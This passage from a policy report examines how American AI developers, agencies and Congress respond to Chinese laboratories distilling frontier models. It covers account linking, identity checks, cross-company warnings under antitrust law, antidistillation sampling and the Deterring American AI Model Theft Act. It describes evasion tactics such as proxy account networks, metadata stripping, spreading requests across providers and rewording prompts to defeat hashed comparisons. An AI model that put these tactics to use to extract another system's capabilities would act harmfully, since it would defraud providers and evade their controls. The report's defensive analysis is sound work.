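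The Alibaba-linked campaign lasted about 45 days, with an average of 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer working with an AI assistant can send that many in a morning. Each account's total traffic may have been higher, because resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, but this mixing would have made the accounts look more ordinary.

A limit on each account has the same weakness as a licence threshold based on volume, because a laboratory can get around it by opening more accounts. With a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account, 16 million exchanges would take 16,000 accounts, fewer than the three companies already had. With a limit of 100, they would take 160,000 accounts, but the programmer would hit the limit within a week. A limit of a few thousand might have slowed Moonshot by forcing it to open more accounts, but it would also have cut off any honest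 business that runs a busy product on Claude.

The developer can do better by linking accounts and counting their use together. Anthropic found that the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Suppose the 24,000 accounts had used 600 payment cards. Each card would connect, on average, 40 accounts and nearly 27,000 exchanges. The developer could then merge any groups that also shared a phone number or a server, until the campaign appeared as a few very large customers.

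But accounts can be linked for innocent reasons. Students at one university may share an internet address, and a consultancy may pay for dozens of clients with one card. A developer therefore needs several links, or one link together with suspicious prompts, before it closes an account. Distillers also try to remove the links, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* describes software that automatically strips identifying metadata from requests.

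Identity checks are most useful against bulk account creation, because a passport is harder to replace than an email address. OpenAI lets one document verify one organization every 90 days, or about four a year. Someone who needed 24,000 verified organizations in a year would have to find about 6,000 people willing to lend their documents, or obtain convincing forgeries. That is possible, but much harder than registering 24,000 email addresses.

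### The signals in the September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended watching for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Heavy use for the price can be a sign of a shared subscription, because a subscriber who pays a flat fee normally leaves some of the allowance unused, while a team that shares an account tries to use all of it.

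A developer could measure this by pricing a subscriber's use at API rates and dividing by the subscription fee. At 9,000 tokens per exchange, the lower of Lambert's estimates, 670 exchanges would use about six million tokens and cost at most $300 at Fable's output price. For an account that did this in one month on a $100 subscription, the ratio would be at most three. Many legitimate subscribers who leave a coding agent running could also reach three. The ratio should be better at detecting a heavily shared subscription than the average account in Anthropic's February disclosure.

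Sudden maximum use from a new account is more suspicious when another account has just closed. A reseller whose account is banned will want to move its traffic to a replacement at once, whereas most new customers spend some time testing. But a company switching from a competitor may also bring all its traffic on the first day. The agencies' signals are a good reason to ask a customer for more information, but a weak one for banning it without asking.

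### Transfer stations, shared subscriptions and nominee companies

A KYC rule would be hardest to apply to transfer stations. The 2024 proposal relies on a provider knowing its resellers and being able to demand to see how they check their customers. A transfer station has no reseller agreement with the developer, and its accounts appear in the developer's records as many unrelated users. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

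Identity checks would make each of those accounts more expensive to replace, and a station would have to pass that cost on to its customers. At least one reseller already charged customers for the accounts it expected to lose. Higher prices might drive away ordinary users first, while a laboratory that values the answers more would keep paying. If the developer identified the station's operator, it still would not know who the customers were, because the customer list would be on the station's own computers.

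When colleagues share a subscription, the developer may have verified the person who bought the account but not the others who use the same password. A developer can ask for a new selfie when an account appears on many devices or seems to be in use around the clock. This would inconvenience the team sharing the account, but also some families and small offices.

A nominee company, whose registered owners act for somebody else, can pass every document check because its documents are genuine. Owners can also easily stay under the 25 per cent threshold, for example by splitting a company equally among five people. The substantial control test is meant to catch such arrangements, but a provider that sees only the company's filings may not learn who controls it.

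Government records offer AI companies limited help in identifying who is behind a customer. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) reports that the Treasury intends to finalize narrowed rules on reporting beneficial owners. Since March 2025 these rules have exempted companies formed in the United States, so a front company formed in Delaware need not tell the Treasury who owns it. Even a complete register would help AI companies only if Congress let them use it. A developer that suspects a customer is fronting for someone else will probably learn more by asking what the customer does and comparing the answer with the prompts it sends.

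### Privacy, cost and lost customers

Some commenters told the Department of Commerce that identity rules would be ineffective because malicious actors knew how to avoid them. Honest customers would still have to hand over identity documents. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the cloud proposal's effects on businesses and on users who value the privacy of sensitive information.

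Some developers have already left because of such checks. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer was tired of handing over identity documents that later leaked, and another cancelled an API subscription. Others wanted to verify their identity but couldn't get the process to work. A few forum posts can't show how common these experiences are.

Anthropic answers the privacy objection by saying that Persona, an outside company, holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't train on identity data. Storing the images with Persona keeps them off Anthropic's systems but puts many people's documents in one place. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the Government Accountability Office has warned about such concentration.

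Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues for systems in which outside companies receive and store as little identity data as possible. For example, a developer could keep a coded fingerprint of each document number and delete the image. It could still detect a second account opened with the same passport. But investigators would have less information for identifying the passport's holder, and tracing people was one of the purposes of the 2024 proposal.

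Commerce estimated that checking a new customer would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. A provider with 100 new foreign accounts a year would spend $9,440 to set up its program, then about $9,000 a year on the checks and an annual update. A large AI company could easily afford this and would automate most of the work. The cost would be a greater burden for a start-up that sells a small model through an API. The department replied that providers could fit their programs to their own risks, that many already collected the same information, and that small resellers could use a larger company's program.

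Foreign customers might switch to providers based abroad. Commenters warned Commerce in 2021 that the threat of restrictions on foreign accounts would have this effect. OpenAI's check also depends on which country issued the document, which doesn't reliably show who the customer works for. A Chinese researcher in Paris who has only a Chinese passport may fail it, while a Singaporean hired by a Beijing laboratory to open accounts may pass.

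Supporters can point to the June order on Fable and Mythos. If Anthropic had already verified its customers, it might have kept serving many of them instead of cutting everyone off.

Strict identity checks could drive ordinary customers to open-weight models, which they can run without proving their identity. The laboratories that the checks are meant to stop could keep seeking access, because they want to learn from the newest American model and can't replace it as easily.

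The usual remedy is to check only riskier customers, as OpenAI does when it asks for documents before granting access to its most advanced models. An exemption for small accounts would be popular with hobbyists and start-ups, but it would have to depend on the combined use of linked accounts, because the average account in Anthropic's disclosure was small. A customer could then lose the exemption because of activity on somebody else's account.

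## Sharing warnings between companies and altering suspect answers

If Anthropic closes the accounts behind a distillation campaign, the operators can move to OpenAI or Google, which may not have seen the behaviour that gave them away. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers "to avoid single-point detection". They advised American companies to compare the activity they see and to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers. Companies have limited their sharing because they fear antitrust law. A company can alter answers without consulting its rivals, but this may harm honest customers.

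### What one company can't see

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing wants 12 million answers and splits its requests equally among three developers, two cloud platforms and a service that offers many models through one connection. Each of the six receives two million requests. If the laboratory uses 4,000 accounts at each, the average account makes 500 requests, fewer than the 670 in Anthropic's February disclosure. A developer that links related accounts might still find its own share of the campaign, but it would underestimate the total and couldn't tell where the traffic went after it banned the accounts.

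The companies also hold different evidence, since a cloud platform knows who paid but may never look at the prompts. The agencies add that distillers try to copy the best capabilities of each American model. One developer might therefore see only programming tasks and another only legal questions, and each could mistake the campaign's requests for those of an ordinary specialized business.

A useful warning helps the recipient recognize the same operator. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a list from CNAS: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. Account indicators could include an email address or payment card shared by many accounts. Network origins are the internet addresses and proxy services behind the requests.

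Hashing turns a text into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. Two companies can compare codes and find that they received the same prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote. But changing one character changes the whole code, so a distiller can defeat the comparison by having software reword every prompt. Behavioural patterns are harder to disguise than internet addresses, which a laboratory can replace in minutes, because a laboratory that needs 100,000 graded proofs has to keep asking for them.

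The sender should also say when the activity happened and why it seemed suspicious. Distillers change routes so quickly that the addresses on a week-old list may be useless, or may now belong to somebody else.

### What the companies have exchanged

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report that the International Center for Law & Economics cites in comments to regulators. The companies were unsure what they could legally share.

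Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, later testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony suggests that the exchanges Bloomberg reported were modest. The public descriptions don't show whether any member has sent another a live list of suspect accounts, or whether a shared warning has stopped a campaign.

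The forum's membership is another limit. It includes leading developers and, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest American cloud platforms. But Just Security points out that it does not include any start-ups or SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. The September advisory lists Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled, so the forum's members could share everything they knew and still miss that part of the campaigns.

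Besides antitrust law, competitive pressure and personal rivalries could also limit cooperation, according to the same article. A company that warns its rivals reveals something about its own detection methods, and perhaps which of its model's abilities are worth copying. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that companies without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If the law were clearer, it would be easier to tell how much of their reluctance was due to antitrust concerns.

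### How antitrust law would treat a warning

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal *per se*, so a good motive is no defence. They judge most others under the rule of reason. The challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The companies can then argue that it also helps competition, for example by improving a product or lowering costs. If they succeed, the challenger can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

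A warning that lists fraudulent accounts and proxy addresses should do well under this test because it contains no prices or product plans and lets each recipient decide for itself what to do. The companies can argue that they compete more vigorously when impostors can't take their work. They can also cite *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925), in which the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about contractors who were using deception to get more cement than their contracts allowed. Just Security also concludes that narrow sharing about distillation would probably survive the rule of reason.

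The antitrust risk grows as companies cooperate more closely. If they agreed to refuse everyone on a common list, a rejected customer could call it a boycott. If they shared detailed usage figures, rivals might learn how much demand a product had. Companies might also want to delay distillation by releasing a powerful model only to trusted partners at first. That works only if the makers of comparable models do the same, because a Chinese laboratory needs access to only one such model. But an agreement to hold back products could look like an agreement to restrict output, which may be illegal *per se*.

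Appealing to national security wouldn't necessarily help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public. The companies therefore need to defend a warning as protection against fraud, not only as a way to slow China down.

Even if the companies would probably win an antitrust suit over sharing warnings, a cautious lawyer may tell them not to share, because private plaintiffs can sue for triple damages. The legal analysis depends on the facts of each exchange, and a warning can become outdated while lawyers review it. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit doesn't concern distillation,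 but it gives their lawyers a recent reason to worry about any contact between rivals.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once had the same fear about sharing warnings of computer attacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement reassured companies about the two agencies but couldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

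Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under this law, private entities do not violate federal antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange information about cyber threats or help one another counter them.

Commentators disagree about whether the act covers distillation. The antitrust article in Just Security argues that the act doesn't cover current AI risks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need. But he said Congress should add terms such as distillation attacks.

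The act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that "solely" violates a consumer's terms of service. A warning about stolen payment cards or hacked accounts therefore has a good claim to protection, much stronger than a warning about a customer who used a real name, paid the bill and then trained a competing model. Most of the campaigns that American companies have described fall between these cases, because their operators used false identities but received the answers through a service that was working normally.

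The law's future is also uncertain. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, with lapses in between. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of 2 November, a ten-year extension was in the House version of the annual defence bill but not the Senate's (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). There was still no long-term renewal by early December.

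Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is blocking a long extension. He wants the law to limit government pressure over social media posts, an issue unrelated to distillation. Daniel had not seen much change in sharing among companies that already took part, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new ones from joining. AI companies that have never shared this way are in that second group.

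### Requests for guidance and an exemption

The Law Reform Institute asked the Justice Department and the FTC for a statement like the one from 2014, confirming that narrow cooperation against distillation and other AI security risks does not raise antitrust concerns. It argued that such a statement would help companies coordinate, which the White House promised to support in NSTM-4. The agencies had added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have asked for public comments on a replacement, and RAND and several other research groups used their comments to ask for guidance on AI.

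The agencies had issued none by early August, according to Just Security. Officials have been cautious in public. In April, Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" but didn't want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

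Officials later commented on a far more ambitious request by AI companies for permission to slow development together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and antitrust exemptions. In October the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Neither response rules out a narrow statement on fraudulent accounts.

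A July bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would also let them coordinate delays in releasing dangerous models if they notified the Justice Department first. A company relying on either protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. The department could ask a court to stop abuses.

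Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The Just Security article on antitrust came from the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors on the bill's text.

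Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns but thought guidance would be useful. One feared that companies would use safety to justify anticompetitive standards, as other industries have. That objection is much weaker against sharing a list of fraudulent accounts. Congress could update the 2015 act to protect the sharing of warnings without settling the argument over slowdowns. H.R. 8283 would create a confidential channel for reports to the government but would not settle what companies may tell one another.

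### A bill to have NIST write guidance

The AI Cyber Defense Act avoids the antitrust question. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to develop voluntary standards and best practices for preventing distillation attacks. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 22 October 2026) identified the act's sponsors as Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and Whitesides, a California Democrat. Both also support the July bill.

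NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary collaboration on open models. The guidance would cover attackers based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or directed by companies there, and NIST's director could designate others. The bill would also create a roundtable of government and industry representatives, but the roundtable's task would be to develop standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

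Harrigan argued that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, then overtake them if the American market faltered. NIST guidance would do little to reduce that incentive directly, since companies could ignore it and distillers would face no penalties under it. It could still help small developers that have no team to study these campaigns. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) had called in July for similar standards on detecting extraction, limiting abusive API use and tracing those responsible.

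Public standards could also reduce the antitrust problem a little, because companies could follow the same advice without agreeing on it among themselves. But distillers can read public standards too, so NIST could safely describe how to link accounts, but not the exact number of requests that should trigger a review.

The bill was new in late October, and Congress had little time left to consider it. If it or the July bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

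### How altered answers weaken a student

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, because a distiller whose account is closed knows at once and opens another. A distiller who doesn't notice the changes will keep paying for bad training data.

A student model imitates its teacher even when the teacher is wrong, so if an altered answer skips a necessary step or uses a faulty method, the student will learn to do the same. A developer could instead shorten the explanation and leave the final answer correct, which would give the student less to learn from without misleading anyone.

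Distillers can limit the damage from altered answers by filtering them out. Suppose a developer puts errors in 100,000 of a million coding answers, and the distiller's automatic tests catch 95 per cent of them. That leaves 5,000 bad answers among 905,000, or about 0.6 per cent. The distiller has wasted a tenth of the answers it bought but still has a good training set. Legal advice and creative writing have no comparable test, so more of the altered answers would get through. The agencies wrote that Chinese companies already used "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A distiller can also send the same question through an account that nobody suspects and compare the two answers.

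Yash Savani, Asher Trockman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a more precise method in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. It changes how the teacher chooses each token of its reasoning. In simplified form, the teacher picks a token *y* with a probability proportional to:

p_T(y) · exp(λ Δ(y))

Here p_T(y) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, Δ(y) estimates how much worse a student would perform after training on it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. The first would have no effect on a student, while the second is harmful enough that λΔ equals 0.7. Multiplying 0.4 by exp(0.7), or about 2, gives the second token a weight of 0.8, against 0.6 for the first. The teacher now picks the harmful token about 57 per cent of the time.

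The developer can't calculate Δ for a rival's unreleased model, so it uses a small stand-in model. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments on mathematics problems, students trained on altered reasoning performed markedly worse than students trained on ordinary reasoning from a teacher of similar accuracy, even when the student was a different model from the stand-in. But a stronger setting also made the teacher less accurate. The experiments used small open models, so it's unclear how well the defence would hold against a large laboratory that filters its data and mixes answers from several teachers.

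### Customers wrongly suspected

Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 9,000 distillers and 9,900 honest customers, so if the developer alters the answers sent to every flagged account, more than half of those affected will be honest customers.

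A customer whose account is closed by mistake can complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives a subtly wrong answer may put it into a program, a contract or a research paper without knowing it is wrong. Companies that test models in bulk and academics who study them are among the customers most likely to look suspicious. If a developer altered its answers to them, they could publish misleading results about its model.

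The policy could also damage trust among customers whom nobody suspects. People who know that a company sometimes makes its answers worse on purpose will have reason to wonder whether any given error was deliberate. A company that secretly degraded a paid service might also face claims that it had deceived its customers. Disclosing the practice in general terms would reduce that risk but encourage distillers to test for it.

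Sharing warnings could increase the harm from wrongly identifying a customer as a distiller. If Anthropic made that mistake and OpenAI and Google accepted its judgement, the customer might get poor answers from all three without knowing why. An agreement between the companies to degrade those answers would also be much harder to defend under antitrust law than an exchange of evidence, because competitors would be agreeing on the quality of what they sell.

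A developer could start with measures less harmful than altering answers, such as hiding detailed reasoning, slowing the account down or asking for proof of identity. It could then alter answers only after finding several independent signs of distillation, and leave answers to medical, legal and security questions unchanged. Distillers might hide their requests among such questions, but honest customers would face less danger if the developer mistook them for distillers.

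## The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

An American AI company can slow a distillation campaign by closing accounts or weakening its model's answers, but the laboratory behind the campaign keeps the data it has already collected. The company has to go to court to seek compensation or stop the laboratory from using that data. Supporters of H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, think existing law gives companies too little help in court. The bill would have the government identify foreign distillers, publish their names and consider penalties.

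### What a company can do under existing law

The most obvious claim is breach of contract. A customer who violates the developer's terms by using the answers to build a competing model may owe damages. But a laboratory that buys through a transfer station has never accepted those terms, and the account may be registered to someone who doesn't exist. Even against a known customer, the developer would have to prove how much the breach cost it.

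Copyright law may also weaken the contract claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against a company that scraped public posts, partly because X was using its terms to create a private copyright in text it didn't own. A court could take the same view of a ban on training with a model's answers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 applies to people who enter a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information does not exceed their access by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably does not violate the act. It is more likely to apply when someone uses stolen passwords or returns under a false name after a ban.

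Trade-secret law looks more promising. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it forbids acquiring that information through misrepresentation. But it expressly allows reverse engineering, and OpenAI can hardly claim that an answer it has sold is secret. It could argue that its hidden chain of thought is secret, or that millions of answers together reveal something secret about the model. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court accepted a similar argument that copying millions of insurance quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

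Copyright offers AI developers the least protection. American law recognizes only human authors, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so a developer probably has no copyright in what its model writes. OpenAI's terms also give the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in an answer. Film studios are in a stronger position because they own the copyright in their characters. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in 2025 over AI videos of those characters.

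That case shows that an American company can sue a Chinese one, at least if the defendant does business in the United States. Collecting damages is harder, because no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments. Prosecutors have a similar problem, since China does not extradite its citizens. A laboratory with no American assets could ignore a case against it.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado judges that the computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are "likely not enough" against large, state-linked campaigns. The center also points out that existing law has no structured process for identifying and designating the people responsible. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed H.R. 8283, sees the bill as a way to close a loophole in the chip controls.

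### The objection about American training data

American AI companies also trained their models on other people's work, often without asking. Townhall reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, accused them of "the largest intellectual property theft in American history". He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works without clear consent. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. CyberScoop accepts that distillation by foreign companies has real national security implications, but it also calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

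Supporters of the bill can answer that the Chinese campaigns relied on deception. Reading a public web page doesn't require a false identity, but Anthropic says the campaigns it found used thousands of fraudulent accounts. The authors could also sue Anthropic in an American court and win a settlement, while Anthropic has little prospect of winning one from a laboratory in Beijing.

This is a good argument for penalising fraud, but a much weaker one for penalising a customer who gives a real name, pays the bill and breaks a ban on training with the model's outputs. Many websites also forbid scraping in their terms, and publishers accuse AI companies of ignoring those terms. H.R. 8283 covers both fraud and simple breaches of terms.

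### What the bill counts as an attack

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House. It defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". Much like the definition the Select Committee proposed in April, it also requires that the extraction get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions, use false or unauthorized credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit training another model on the closed model's answers.

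The bill sets no minimum number of requests, and the model trained on the answers doesn't have to compete with the original. The distiller doesn't have to be Chinese either, because "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out an attack. A start-up in Berlin that used 500 answers to improve an email filter would qualify as one if the original model's terms prohibited that use.

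Officials rarely see a laboratory's training data, so the bill lets them infer the purpose from circumstances. These include the volume and timing of requests, a focus on particular abilities, coordinated accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar clues to accuse MiniMax. But a company that tests rival models heavily before releasing its own could produce much the same pattern.

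The bill exempts training that follows the model's terms or that the owner has authorized. It does not cover open-weight models or American distillers. If a researcher in Boston and another in Toronto broke the same terms, only the one in Toronto would risk sanctions under the bill.

The bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", foreign entities that knowingly supply accounts to people in a country of concern whose location would otherwise bar them. The countries of concern are China, Russia and any others under an American arms embargo that the government designates. The provider's customers don't need to be distilling anything, so a transfer station that served only students in Shanghai could face sanctions. The bill exempts services that merely disguise a user's location so that people can reach the internet for free expression.

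### The assessment, the list and the penalties

The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to determine which foreign entities had carried out attacks or supplied accounts. It would also examine whether foreign government agencies had helped, how many attacks had taken place in the previous two calendar years, and how much harm the successful ones had done. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress within 210 days of enactment and update them annually for three years. The report would have to be unclassified but could include a classified annex.

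Just Security argues that this process is valuable because sanctions normally rest on evidence the public never sees. It predicts that the assessment will show how far each laboratory's models depended on distillation, which the public record does not yet establish. But the bill doesn't directly require that. It requires an account of the "economic and national security consequences" of successful attacks, which officials could provide by estimating lost American sales.

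The public AI Model Extraction Attackers List would name those that the assessments found had conducted or directed attacks "in the past year". Huizenga wants the list to shame them, according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. Because of the time limit, a list compiled in 2027 could leave out DeepSeek, whose distillation the September advisory dated to no later than mid-2025. A transfer station would appear only if officials found that it had itself conducted or directed an attack.

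Being on the public list carries no legal penalty. To impose one, the bill relies on the End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, which decides who goes on the Entity List. Within 210 days of enactment, the committee would have to vote on whether to add the identified entities and any affiliates in which they own at least a 50% stake.

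This provision seems to be misworded. The required vote covers only attacks, or help with attacks, that take place after the first assessment is complete. If officials took the full 180 days for that assessment, they would have 30 days left to catch new attacks and hold the vote. The vote would not have to cover the companies named in the first assessment, presumably the bill's main targets, unless they attacked again. BIS could still list them under its existing rules, but the bill would not require it to decide whether to do so.

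The sanctions provision does cover companies from the first assessment. It allows but doesn't require the president to block their property under IEEPA, with exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and authorized intelligence work. It doesn't waive IEEPA's requirement of a national emergency, so the president would probably have to declare one or rely on one already in force.

Huizenga proposed a revised version in June, which the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) sets out in full. It has the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, lead the assessment, designate further countries of concern and keep the public list. It also drops a requirement that the president act through the secretary of state when imposing sanctions. Most of the work would fall to the department that runs the Entity List, but Commerce would also be responsible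 for a diplomatic strategy that the assessment must include. The revision keeps the original definition of an attack and the flawed wording about the vote.

### One company, from suspicion to sanctions

Suppose the June version became law on 1 February 2027 and Heron, an imaginary AI developer in Shenzhen, was buying Claude's answers through a transfer station. The table shows how Heron's case might proceed.

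| Date | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic links 3,000 accounts to Heron and tells Commerce | Anthropic, because reporting is voluntary |
| By 31 July | Commerce finishes the assessment and names Heron | Commerce, if it finds the evidence too weak |
| Soon afterwards | Commerce puts Heron on the public list | Nobody, though the bill sets no date for publication |
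| By 30 August | Commerce reports to Congress, and the End-User Review Committee votes on attacks since the assessment | A majority of the committee can vote against listing |
| Any time after Commerce names Heron | The president blocks Heron's property | The president, who does not have to give a reason |

If Heron stopped in March, the committee would not have to vote on it in August. If Heron came back through new accounts on 5 August and Commerce identified it on 20 August, the committee would have ten days to decide. If Commerce needed until 10 September to identify it, the deadline would already have passed, and the bill sets no later one.

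If Heron were placed on the Entity List, it would have a harder time buying American chips and software but could keep its American bank account. If the president then imposed blocking sanctions, the bank would have to freeze the account and American companies would have to stop dealing with Heron. Anyone who wilfully broke the sanctions could face a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. The sanctions would not reach Heron's money and servers in Shenzhen, and Heron would still have the model it had trained.

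### The bill's route through Congress

Huizenga introduced the bill on 15 April 2026. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* cites a Bloomberg report on a draft, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and some larger companies as possible targets. Bloomberg described the bill as Congress's first major response to concerns at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which connects it to the February disclosures as a group but not to OpenAI's memo in particular. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April.

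Sponsors often try to attach bills like this to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga drafted his June version as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. On 17 June FDD Action called for sanctions and penalties against distillation, in a package that also included several bills on chips and cloud access.

The House almost certainly did not adopt the amendment. E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reports that the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may offer on the floor, allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others. The House Rules Committee barred any amendment it had not listed, apart from procedural ones. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a record of the floor amendments, shows only one from Huizenga, on transferring missile technology to the other members of AUKUS, the security pact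 with Australia and Britain. None of the amendments it describes matches the model theft bill, but number 43 is missing from the record, so a little doubt remains. House Republicans (2026) announced the defence bill's passage on 23 July.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had already sent its own defence bill to the full Senate on 15 June, as Bill Sponsor's *S. 4784* (2026) shows. Seven weeks later, four senators introduced a counterpart to Huizenga's bill, the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, lists the sponsors as the Republicans Hagerty and Tim Scott and the Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. Like the House bill, the BLADE Act would have the government publicly expose foreign distillers, and would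 authorize export controls and financial sanctions against them.

The Senate referred BLADE to the Banking Committee, which Scott chairs. His support was a good sign for the bill, but it came late in the session. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the defence bill that the House had passed with the Senate committee's version.

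Negotiators from the two chambers can add provisions that neither version contains, so they could still add the distillation bills. But the three export-control bills that Scott agreed to attach on 3 December did not include his own distillation bill. By early December, neither distillation bill was confirmed for the final text, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January.

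### Proposed repairs

Maldonado supports the House bill but wants Congress to make four changes first. The most important is a narrower definition of an attack. Under the current wording, a company could extend the reach of federal sanctions by editing its terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Maldonado would require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. Most of the campaigns Anthropic described would still qualify, but the Berlin start-up with its 500 answers would not. Congress would still need to define how much extraction counts as systematic.

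She also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list and gives companies no way to contest their inclusion. It also bars officials from publishing an AI company's confidential information without that company's permission. Anthropic could therefore supply most of the evidence against a competitor and then refuse to let the public see it. Disclosure matters because it lets outsiders check the government's claims. They could find the errors in the September advisory only because the agencies had published dates and model names.

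Her third change would protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. The existing exemption covers only researchers who follow the terms of use or have permission. A doctoral student in Toronto who violated a closed model's terms by distilling it for a paper could end up on the same public list as a Chinese laboratory.

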